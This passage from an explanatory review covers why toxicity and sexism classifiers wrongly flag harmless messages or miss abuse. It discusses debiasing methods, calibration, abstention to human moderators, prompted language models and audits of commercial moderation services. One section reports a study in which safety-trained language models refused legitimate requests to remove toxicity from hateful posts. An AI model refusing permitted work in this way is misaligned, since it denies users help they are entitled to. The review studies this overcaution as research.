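If these estimates are about right, the gain on templates came from catching more misogyny, and the classifier still flagged over half of the harmless sentences. In Italian, the penalty raised the subgroup AUC on templates only from 0.473 to 0.486, still no better than guessing.

Because the penalty covers all words, it could weaken the influence of a name that nobody had listed, though Attanasio and colleagues didn't test personal names. They also used low entropy to list words that ordinary BERT had overfitted to. In the English tweets, these included "girls", "shut" and "trying" as well as insults. Many of the listed words occur almost entirely in one class, so such a list might miss "Kat", as Wiegand and colleagues' PMI list did. Attanasio and colleagues warn that the lists are incomplete.

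### Training for the worst-performing group

If 950 messages have an average loss of 0.1 and the other 50 have an average loss of 2.0, the overall average is only 0.195. Ordinary training can therefore leave a small group with a high error rate. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group DRO ("distributionally robust optimisation"):

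$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_g$ for the average loss in group $g$. In practice, the program gives each group a weight $q_g$ and repeatedly multiplies it by $e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_g}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. After each multiplication, it rescales the weights to add up to 1, so groups with high losses gain influence over training.

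Each group combines an attribute with a label. Training data for a sexism classifier might have four groups: sexist and harmless messages, each with and without the word "women". Because both labels have their own groups, the method addresses false positives and missed abuse together. But someone has to define the groups beforehand, so this method can't catch a name that nobody suspected of being a false signal either.

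Group DRO can also fail when a large network memorises the training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found this with BERT on sentence pairs, grouped by label and by whether they contained negation words. After full training, accuracy in the worst group was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% without it. When they stopped training early, it was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% without it, but group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

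### Debiased training that raised false positives

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested methods that had worked on other language tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset.

One method trains the classifier together with a second model whose only input is how often listed words occur. Their predictions are combined during training, so if the second model already gives odds of 9 to 1 that a tweet is toxic, the classifier has little left to learn from that tweet. The developer discards the second model after training. Another method filters the training data, for example by keeping only the third that is hardest for an ordinary model.

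| Training | FPR, identity terms | FPR, swear words | F1, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 64.7% | 0.923 |
| Helper sees swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | 0.856 |
| Helper sees swear words, slurs and identity terms | 11.2% | 44.6% | 0.869 |
| Random third of the data | 9.3% | 67.2% | 0.922 |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 0.926 |

The helper reduced false positives on swearing but slightly increased them on identity terms such as "gay" and "female". Training on the hardest third of the examples reduced false positives on identity terms. Zhou and colleagues don't report false negative rates, but F1 on tweets with identity terms stayed almost the same while false positives fell, so this model must have missed more toxic tweets.

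The Founta data may be a poor test for identity terms, because the correlation between containing such a term and being labelled toxic was only 0.04, which left almost no artifact to remove. We can therefore infer less from the results about datasets like Waseem and Hovy's, where "women" strongly predicts the label. Debiasing failed completely on the Davidson tweets, which came from searches for slurs and swear words.

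Zhou and colleagues recommend correcting labels instead, based on an experiment with African-American English. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-3 rewrite tweets labelled toxic in a dialect closer to that of white Americans, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier judged the rewrite harmless. This changed 954 labels and cut the false positive rate for African-American English from 16.8% to 12.7%, while the helper method cut it to 16.1%. F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.916 with the corrected labels.

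Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, also studied dialect, not names or identity terms. (Their report went online in 2025 but dates from December 2020.) They added an adversary, which is a second classifier that tries to recognise the dialect from RoBERTa's internal representation. In one version, training adjusts RoBERTa to minimise

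$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dialect}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dialect}}$ is the adversary's loss and $\lambda$ sets its influence. RoBERTa thus benefits when the adversary fails.

With the original mix of labels, this did not change the 8.9% rate at which the classifier wrongly labelled African-American English tweets as abusive. After Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix of labels, the rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but it rose from 4.9% to 5.9% for the other dialect. The share of tweets wrongly labelled "normal" fell in both dialects, so the gap narrowed partly because the model flagged more tweets overall.

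### UNMASK: shortcuts as logical expressions

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for shortcuts and the grouping of training data. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "idiot" or "stupid".
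2. The system runs every expression on the labelled comments and keeps those that predict a label in two separate portions of the data. On a set of online comments, this and the removal of duplicates and faulty code reduced 1,695 candidates to 10.
3. GPT-4o edits comments to make an expression false while preserving the correct label, and a different language model checks the edits. If the classifier's toxicity score falls consistently, the pattern counts as a shortcut.
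4. For each shortcut, the system draws equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without the pattern. It then retrains only the classifier's last layer on these comments.

The measure in the third step is the average change in the probability $p$ of the label that the pattern predicts, from the original comment $x$ to the edited one $x'$:

$$\Delta p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[p(x'_j)-p(x_j)\right]$$

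This step separates patterns in the data from patterns a model uses. On sentence pairs, the expression with the strongest statistical link to a label failed the editing test on both BERT and RoBERTa.

All ten patterns passed on the comments. Removing words about sexual orientation lowered BERT's toxicity score by an average of 49 percentage points, and removing religious words lowered it by 43. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, 67 points. When several patterns occurred in one comment, the system removed them together, so these figures overstate the effect of each one.

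The test shows that a classifier relies on a word, but not that this reliance is wrong. "Idiot", for example, is often what makes a comment toxic. A racist remark may also stop being racist when an editor removes the word for the group. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Someone still has to decide which of the ten patterns a classifier should stop using.

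#### What the retraining changed

The researchers measured the result on comments from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests in which the data change between training and use or some groups are rare. The comments mention eight identity groups. The researchers split each group's comments into toxic and harmless, which gives 16 cells, and the table shows the accuracy in the worst cell. For every row after the first, they retrained BERT with the same method and changed only how they found the patterns.

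| Source of patterns | Accuracy in worst cell | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| PMI words that pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without those tests | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

UNMASK found six of the eight identity groups without using any identity labels. The PMI list contained only insults and found none of the groups. With RoBERTa, UNMASK raised worst-cell accuracy from 55.7% to 72.1%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used groups labelled by hand.

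A model's accuracy on the group of comments it handles worst can improve without any fall in false positives. Ordinary BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. After retraining, it missed at most about 28%. Ravuru and Srivastava don't give false positive rates for the retrained model. It may have flagged more harmless comments, because its average accuracy fell by 1.6 points even though it caught more of these toxic ones.

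They do report false positives and missed toxic comments separately for a version that uses a helper, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Compared with the average of the three simpler ways of finding patterns, UNMASK's patterns led to fewer false positives for all eight groups, by up to 6.1 points, but also made the classifier miss more toxic comments about every group, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Accuracy averaged 77.6% over the 16 cells, practically the same as for ordinary BERT (77.7%).

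UNMASK failed to find two groups, "male" and "female", which matter most for sexism. This may be because those words are weak predictors of toxicity in these comments, as "female" was in Perspective's first model. A dataset of sexist tweets, where the association is stronger, would be a fairer test.

UNMASK is better suited than a word list to finding a name that nobody suspected, because its expressions can combine words. Only 35% of the public tweets that mention Kat are labelled sexist, but the share is 71% among those that fit the expression "mentions Kat and does not mention Andre". GPT-4o would still have to propose that expression, and it would have to apply to enough tweets to pass the statistical tests. UNMASK can't detect shortcuts that depend on topic or style and can't be written as this kind of expression.

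### Whether confidence is equally reliable

A website might remove comments automatically only when the classifier is very confident. This is safe only if the scores mean the same thing for every group. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested this with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 training comments and 20,000 test comments from news sites. The calibration error sorts predictions into 15 bins by score and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

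$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of comments in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If the classifier is 90% confident on average in one bin but right only 80% of the time, that bin has an error of 0.10.

Surana compared ordinary training with group DRO and with a simpler reweighting that multiplies each comment's loss by $N/(G\,n_g)$, where $N$ is the total number of comments, $G$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ is the number of comments in that comment's group. These weights would give every group the same total weight, but Surana capped them at 50.

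| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, no group mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| ECE, women mentioned | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| ECE, white people mentioned | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| BPSN AUC, women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 |
| BNSP AUC, women | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Extra errors when a comment mentions women | 3.6 points | 4.1 points | 3.8 points |

Both alternatives raised the BPSN AUC for women, which should mean fewer false positives, but lowered the BNSP AUC, which risks missing abuse. At a threshold of 0.5, comments that mention women still had a higher error rate than comments that mention no group, and the gap didn't shrink. Surana doesn't split that error rate into false positives and missed abuse.

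The most worrying result is the rise in very high scores for harmless comments that mention white people. Ordinary training gave 0.5% of these comments a toxicity score above 0.9, compared with 10.4% for reweighting and 9.3% for group DRO. A site that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore wrongly remove about 20 times as many of them after either intervention. The score for "His skin is white like the Clintons", which Surana counts as harmless, rose from 0.91 to 0.99 under both. Someone who checked only the BPSN AUC would have expected an improvement.

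The evidence that ordinary training produces unequally calibrated models is weaker than it looks, because measured calibration error tends to be larger in small samples. Only 566 test comments mention women and 83 mention Jewish people, compared with 18,217 that mention no group. For women, the estimated gap of 0.029 is near the bottom of its confidence interval (0.026 to 0.060), as expected if random noise inflates the measure. Noise is unlikely to explain the increase from 0.087 to 0.257 for white people under reweighting, since both figures come from the same comments.

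Group DRO may also do better with other settings. In Surana's experiment, comments that mention no group kept 83% of the weight, so training focused on them instead of on the small groups.

Surana tried to repair the scores afterwards by giving each group its own threshold, but this increased the gap in error rates for women from 3.6 to 4.7 points.

### Sending uncertain comments to people

Instead of forcing a decision on every comment, a classifier can abstain when it is unsure and leave the decision to a moderator. Surana defined confidence as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the toxicity score, and measured errors among the comments that the classifier still decided. These are the results for ordinary training:

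| Share decided automatically | Error rate | Extra errors, women | Extra errors, white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 3.6 points | 19.9 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 2.0 points | 13.1 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | 1.1 points | 13.5 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 0.1 points | 11.4 points |

The classifier got about 1,070 of the 20,000 test comments wrong. Sending moderators the 2,000 comments it was least certain about would catch about 640 of these errors, so nearly a third of the comments they read would be ones the classifier got wrong. That is a good use of their time, provided they judge the comments correctly. Sending 6,000 would leave only about 105 errors.

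Abstention works much less well for comments about white people because the classifier is confident in many of its errors, so moderators would never see them. It fails altogether with group DRO, where the error rate among the remaining comments rises as the classifier abstains more. A developer therefore can't choose a training method and add human review later without testing the two together.

Human review can catch some errors caused by a name that nobody suspected. In the word-count example, the invented name raised a harmless message's score from 0.20 to 0.58, which is uncertain enough for the classifier to abstain and leave the decision to a moderator. If the message had scored 0.50 without the name, the name would have raised the score to 0.84, and a moderator might never have seen the message. To find such errors, moderators would also have to review a random sample of the comments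 that the classifier removed with high confidence.

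## Language models and deployed moderation systems

A large language model can judge messages from a prompt, so nobody has to train it on a skewed dataset. The name "Kat" came to predict sexism because of which tweets Waseem and Hovy collected and how they labelled them, and a model given only a definition and a message doesn't learn from those labels. Prompted models still flag harmless messages about women, but for other reasons, and some also miss abuse of women.

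### How associations enter without labelled messages

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If a name or a word for a group often appears near abuse in that text, the model can learn to associate the two. GPT-2 continued "my best friend, Donald" with "Trump" for this reason. The pretraining text may also include labelled datasets, since several copies of Waseem and Hovy's tweets are public.

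Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive output. If their examples of harmful text mention certain groups or topics more often than their other examples do, the model may avoid those subjects even when the context is harmless. Developers have also used Perspective, an older toxicity classifier, to filter training text and grade models' output, so a false signal in Perspective can influence a model that was not trained on Perspective's data.

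The prompt is the third source of false signals. It may define sexism more broadly than the annotators did, and any examples it includes act as a small training set, which can be skewed like a large one.

Outside researchers cannot easily tell these causes apart because developers of commercial models publish little about their training data. Most studies therefore change the message or the prompt and record how the verdict changes.

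### Harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on comments that annotators had not labelled toxic, offensive or hateful. The comments came from news sites (Civil Comments), from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites (SBIC), and from a mix of platforms (IsHate). A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them by whether they contained an explicit insult, slur or swear word. GPT-4o then either answered yes or no when asked whether a comment was toxic, or rated its toxicity from 1 to 5. These false positive rates follow from the published counts:

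| Collection | Offensive words | Comments | "Yes, toxic" | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | no | 28,619 | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Civil Comments | yes | 1,381 | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| SBIC | no | 23,457 | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| SBIC | yes | 6,462 | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| IsHate | no | 13,605 | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| IsHate | yes | 4,264 | 73.2% | 56.7% |

With the yes-or-no question, GPT-4o was five to nine times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive word. But most harmless comments contain no offensive word, so comments without one still account for many of the false positives. Wang and colleagues put their share at roughly half, though by their own counts it is 26% in IsHate, 42% in SBIC and 70% in Civil Comments.

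The 73% for IsHate is probably too high because IsHate's labels concern hate speech, while the question was about toxicity. An insult unrelated to anyone's group is not hate speech, but GPT-4o would be right to call it toxic.

The wording of the question also works like a threshold. Counting only ratings of 4 or 5 removed 62–84% of the false positives on comments without offensive words. The test included no toxic comments, so it doesn't measure how much more toxicity GPT-4o would miss with this cutoff.

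To look for causes other than offensive words, the researchers turned to three other models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B. They took short harmless comments that a model had flagged, and asked the same model who had most likely written each one and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo imagined someone in a heated online debate. They then measured whether a topic, such as politics, was closer in meaning to the imagined scene than to the comment itself. A topic's index $I$ is the share of comments for which the scene was closer, minus the share for which it was further away. The final measure compares comments the model wrongly flagged with comments it correctly passed:

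$$\Delta I = I_{\text{flagged}} - I_{\text{passed}}$$

If 80% of the scenes for flagged comments moved towards politics and 20% moved away, the index for flagged comments is 0.6. If the split for passed comments was 65% to 35%, their index is 0.3, and the difference between the two indexes is also 0.3.

In all three models, the difference between flagged and passed comments was strongly positive for debate, conspiracy and politics. It was small for gender, although Llama's was slightly higher for women. The models produced scenes about women more readily than scenes about men for flagged comments, but the small difference from passed comments gives little evidence that an association with women caused the false positives.

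Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined scene may also have nothing to do with why a model flagged a comment. In a more direct second experiment, they put a phrase in front of 5,000 harmless comments and compared "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:" with "In a discussion about something, someone commented:". Mentioning a Republican raised the false positive rate from 5.6% to 6.6% for Llama, from 1.0% to 2.1% for GPT-3.5, and from 0.6% to 0.8% for GPT-4. So the association does affect decisions, though it added only eight flags for GPT-4, and none of the phrases tested mentioned women.

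The researchers suggest two causes, skewed topics in the pretraining text and safety training that penalises some themes too heavily, but they tested neither.

### Changing only the group

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four newer models from Chinese companies in September 2026. It used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each with seven versions that differed only in the group named. Annotators had confirmed 325 of the templates as hateful and 96 as harmless. The models labelled every sentence and gave a short reason.

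For each group $g$, the paper calculates an excess error, which compares the group with the other six on the same templates:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misjudged template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 if it did not. A positive value means more errors for that group than for the others. These are the results for women:

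| Model | Hateful templates where the group changed the verdict | Excess misses, women | Excess false positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 points | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 points | 0.0 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 points | −1.2 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

Hy4's main error was missing hateful sentences about women. It missed 32 of 325, or about 10%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets would instead be more likely to flag a sentence because it mentions women.

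The models' stated reasons suggest how this happens. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as a "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Its reasons differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates that it did not flag for women but flagged for at least one other group. This account is plausible but not demonstrated, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict, and the researchers sorted the explanations with simple text patterns.

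On harmless templates, the differences between groups largely disappear. The excess for women ranged from −1.2 to 1.4 points, and with 96 templates, one wrongly flagged sentence adds about one point. The largest clear gap was 3.6 points, for Black people with GLM. On all of HateCheck's harmless texts, GLM's false positive rate was 10.4% for Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. However, 8 of the 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

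None of the four models can have flagged every mention of every group, which would also give an excess error of zero, because their overall scores are too high. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of hateful and harmless texts that a model labels correctly, and all four models scored at least 0.953 on the whole of HateCheck. At that score, a model can have flagged at most 9.4% of the harmless texts, even if it caught every hateful one. Perspective flagged 52% of the harmless texts in December 2020. MiniMax flagged 16% of the objections that quote hate, compared with 84% for Perspective.

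That is a large improvement, but HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the models' training data may have included it. Real comments are also harder to classify than template sentences.

All four models gave the same wrong answer on 26 texts, and 24 of those were attacks on individuals or on groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected. One was "She should be killed", which HateCheck labels as not hateful because it doesn't attack a woman for being a woman. Few moderators would object to flagging that sentence, but anyone using these models to measure hate speech would wrongly include it. The people who labelled the tweets about Kat also disagreed about when an attack on a woman counts as sexist.

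### What a definition in the prompt can change

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* also repeated its test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, so the models should have treated women like the other groups. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

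Leaving a group out of the definition had a clearer effect than including one. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The reason given in its output was that immigrants were not on the list.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiment on Arabic comments fits this pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra stopped flagging most criticism of men when the annotators' definition of sexism, which excludes sexism against men, replaced a gender-neutral one. The table shows averages over three runs on 1,347 comments. The false positive rates are estimated from the published counts and recall.

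| Worked examples in the prompt | Definition | False positives | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | gender-neutral | 270 | 35% | 0.875 |
| None | annotators' | 235 | 30% | 0.885 |
| 24 | gender-neutral | 238 | 31% | 0.897 |
| 24 | annotators' | 206 | 27% | 0.888 |

The annotators' definition cut false positives by about 13%, whether or not the prompt contained examples. False positives fell by 25–26% on comments in Moroccan dialect but not at all on those in Saudi dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga don't explain the difference, but criticism of men may have been more common in the Moroccan comments.

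Adding 24 labelled examples helped about as much as changing the definition. Together, the two changes removed almost a quarter of the false positives without lowering recall, which a higher threshold could not have done. A developer can make both changes in an afternoon without training a model.

GPT-5.6 Terra still flagged about 27% of the comments that the majority had judged not sexist. These comments come from videos about topics like divorce and the hijab, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary messages.

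To find out what the remaining errors had in common, one of the researchers sorted 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged both with and without examples, and that two fine-tuned Arabic models had judged correctly. The largest groups were:

- religious advice or rules about modesty (35 comments)
- neutral debate about gender roles, money or law (22)
- attacks on one particular woman (12)

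A typical comment from the second group says that someone has to help at home if a wife is always working and studying, and asks when she will have time for her husband. All three annotators judged it not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra seems to react to the subject of women's roles, much as older classifiers reacted to the word "women", although nobody has tested whether particular words cause this reaction.

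Whether some of these verdicts are wrong depends on whose judgement is the standard. All three annotators considered 23 of the 35 religious comments not sexist, but a reader who thinks that rules about women's dress are sexist in themselves would agree with the model. On Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83–85% of the time with the two annotators who called more than half the comments sexist, but 73% of the time with the annotator who called 35% sexist, so it would have looked less accurate if that annotator's labels had been the standard.

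The labelled data that cause artifacts also help a classifier learn what its annotators count as sexist, whereas a prompted model has only the definition and a few examples. Among comments that all three annotators judged not sexist, the fine-tuned models flagged 12–14% and the prompted GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 18–23%.

These results don't necessarily contradict the identity swaps, where the models were too lenient about women, because both the models and the tasks were different. When the prompt asks about sexism, any comment on women's roles is relevant. A prompt about hate speech sets a higher threshold, which a model can raise further for one group. Template sentences such as "I love women" are also much easier to recognize as harmless than advice to wear a hijab, so a model that does well on harmless templates may still flag too many real discussions about women.

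None of these studies swaps the names of public figures in a language model's moderation prompt, so they don't show whether such a model would treat "How annoying is this Kat" differently if the comment named another contestant. Famous names would matter more than other names because pretraining text contains so much about the people who have them.

### Refusals to rewrite hateful text

Safety training can also make a model refuse a legitimate task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models by asking them to remove the toxicity from hateful or offensive posts while keeping the meaning. A model that refuses wrongly treats a request to clean up abuse as a request to produce it. This differs from the usual false positive because the posts were in fact toxic.

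Refusal rates on three English datasets ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%. They were highest on the dataset with the most words for social groups. Im and colleagues then compared each category's share of the refusals with its share of the original posts:

| Target of the post | Share of refusals ÷ share of posts |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

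At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of all posts would refuse about 16% of posts about nationality and 8% of posts about gender. The models therefore refused abuse about gender less often than other abuse, which resembles the leniency in the identity swaps.

This comparison controls for much less than a swap test, though, because posts about nationality differ from posts about gender in more than their target, and models tended to refuse the more toxic posts. Another language model labeled the refusals, which included answers that rewrote the text but added a moral lecture. Its labels agreed only moderately well with those of human annotators (κ of about 0.7, compared with 0.88 between the two humans). The nine models tested are also older, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B.

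One result suggests that refusals depend heavily on a text's surface form. Im and colleagues had English posts translated into Chinese, rewritten in Chinese by GPT-4o mini, and translated back into English. The refusal rate on one dataset fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. They suspect that safety training focuses on English and that models detect less abuse in Chinese, so refusals may have fallen partly because the model failed to detect abuse in the posts.

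### Perspective and the drag queens' tweets

Many websites send each comment to a moderation service and get back a score, rather than prompting a language model themselves. Perspective is the service researchers have studied most.

Perspective's best-known failure on real messages comes from a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, who used it to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports the study's main result, that a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues attributed this to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that drag queens exchange and that help them cope with hostility from others.

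Part of the gap may arise because Perspective scores rudeness, not hatred, and white nationalists can write politely. Samory and colleagues also found that sexist tweets with a kindly tone got low toxicity scores. Reclaimed slurs and identity terms could explain another part of the gap, but an account's average score can't separate these causes. To separate them, a tester would have to rescore the tweets without the identity terms, or compare the tweets with equally rude ones by other people.

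Reclaimed slurs can mislead a service that handles identity terms correctly. SiftNinja correctly classified all of HateCheck's neutral and positive statements about groups, but Sabadin and colleagues quote its accuracy on reclaimed slurs as only about 18%.

Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February and does not directly help users move to another service. It says AI has evolved and there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

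A website that switches services will have to recheck its threshold by measuring false positives and missed abuse on its own comments, because a score of 0.7 from one service may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Researchers lose the chance to repeat older experiments. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw had retrained the model without announcing it.

### An audit of five commercial services

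Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five services: OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language service, Amazon Comprehend and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries based on four datasets. Like any customer, they could see only what the services returned, not the models or their training data.

The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, and harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. All five also missed implicit hate, which expresses contempt in coded language without slurs or group names, especially often when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

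A moderation service that uses identity terms as a shortcut for detecting hate will flag harmless sentences that contain them and miss hateful sentences that don't. Both errors harm LGBTQIA+ people.

Hartmann and colleagues do not list women among the groups whose content the audited services over-flag. This agrees with the HateCheck results for general hate speech classifiers, which tended to score texts about women too low. It is little evidence about classifiers built specifically for sexism, because the audited services detect hate or toxicity in general.

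An auditor who reports only false positives can get a misleading picture. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system understands worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. A system that recognises almost no abuse in a language will also flag almost nothing harmless. (Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a vendor in this field.)

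Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers explain their services' limitations and give better guidance on choosing thresholds. Thresholds also matter when reading the audit, because a service returns a score and the website decides what to do with it.

### From a wrong score to a removed post

A false positive rate describes a classifier's output on a researcher's test messages, and none of these tests measures how many posts are removed. Whether a real post stays up also depends on the site's threshold, whether the site removes flagged posts automatically, and the outcome of any appeal. If a classifier wrongly flags 100 comments a day, a site with automatic deletion removes all 100, while a site whose moderators review every flagged comment and wrongly uphold one in ten removes only 10, although the classifier's false positive rate is the same.

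Dias Oliva and colleagues could score the drag queens' tweets only because the tweets were available to collect. Their study therefore shows what could happen if a platform relied on Perspective, not that Twitter had removed anything.

Evidence of actual removals comes from other kinds of sources. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled users said platforms had wrongly censored posts about disability. Some of these users then censored themselves or withdrew. They also cite findings that women and racial, gender and sexual minorities often experience more moderation than other users. Sabadin and colleagues refer to documented cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America where platforms censored posts because of keywords taken out of context.

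Companies' internal records would be better evidence, because they can show what a deployed system did to real users' posts. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, begins with documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. The documents included a statistic on errors by the algorithms Meta used to detect terrorist content, though not sexism.

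None of these works shows that a post was removed because it contained a person's name or the word "women". Showing this would require the removed posts, their classifier scores, and a way to rescore each post with the name or word changed.
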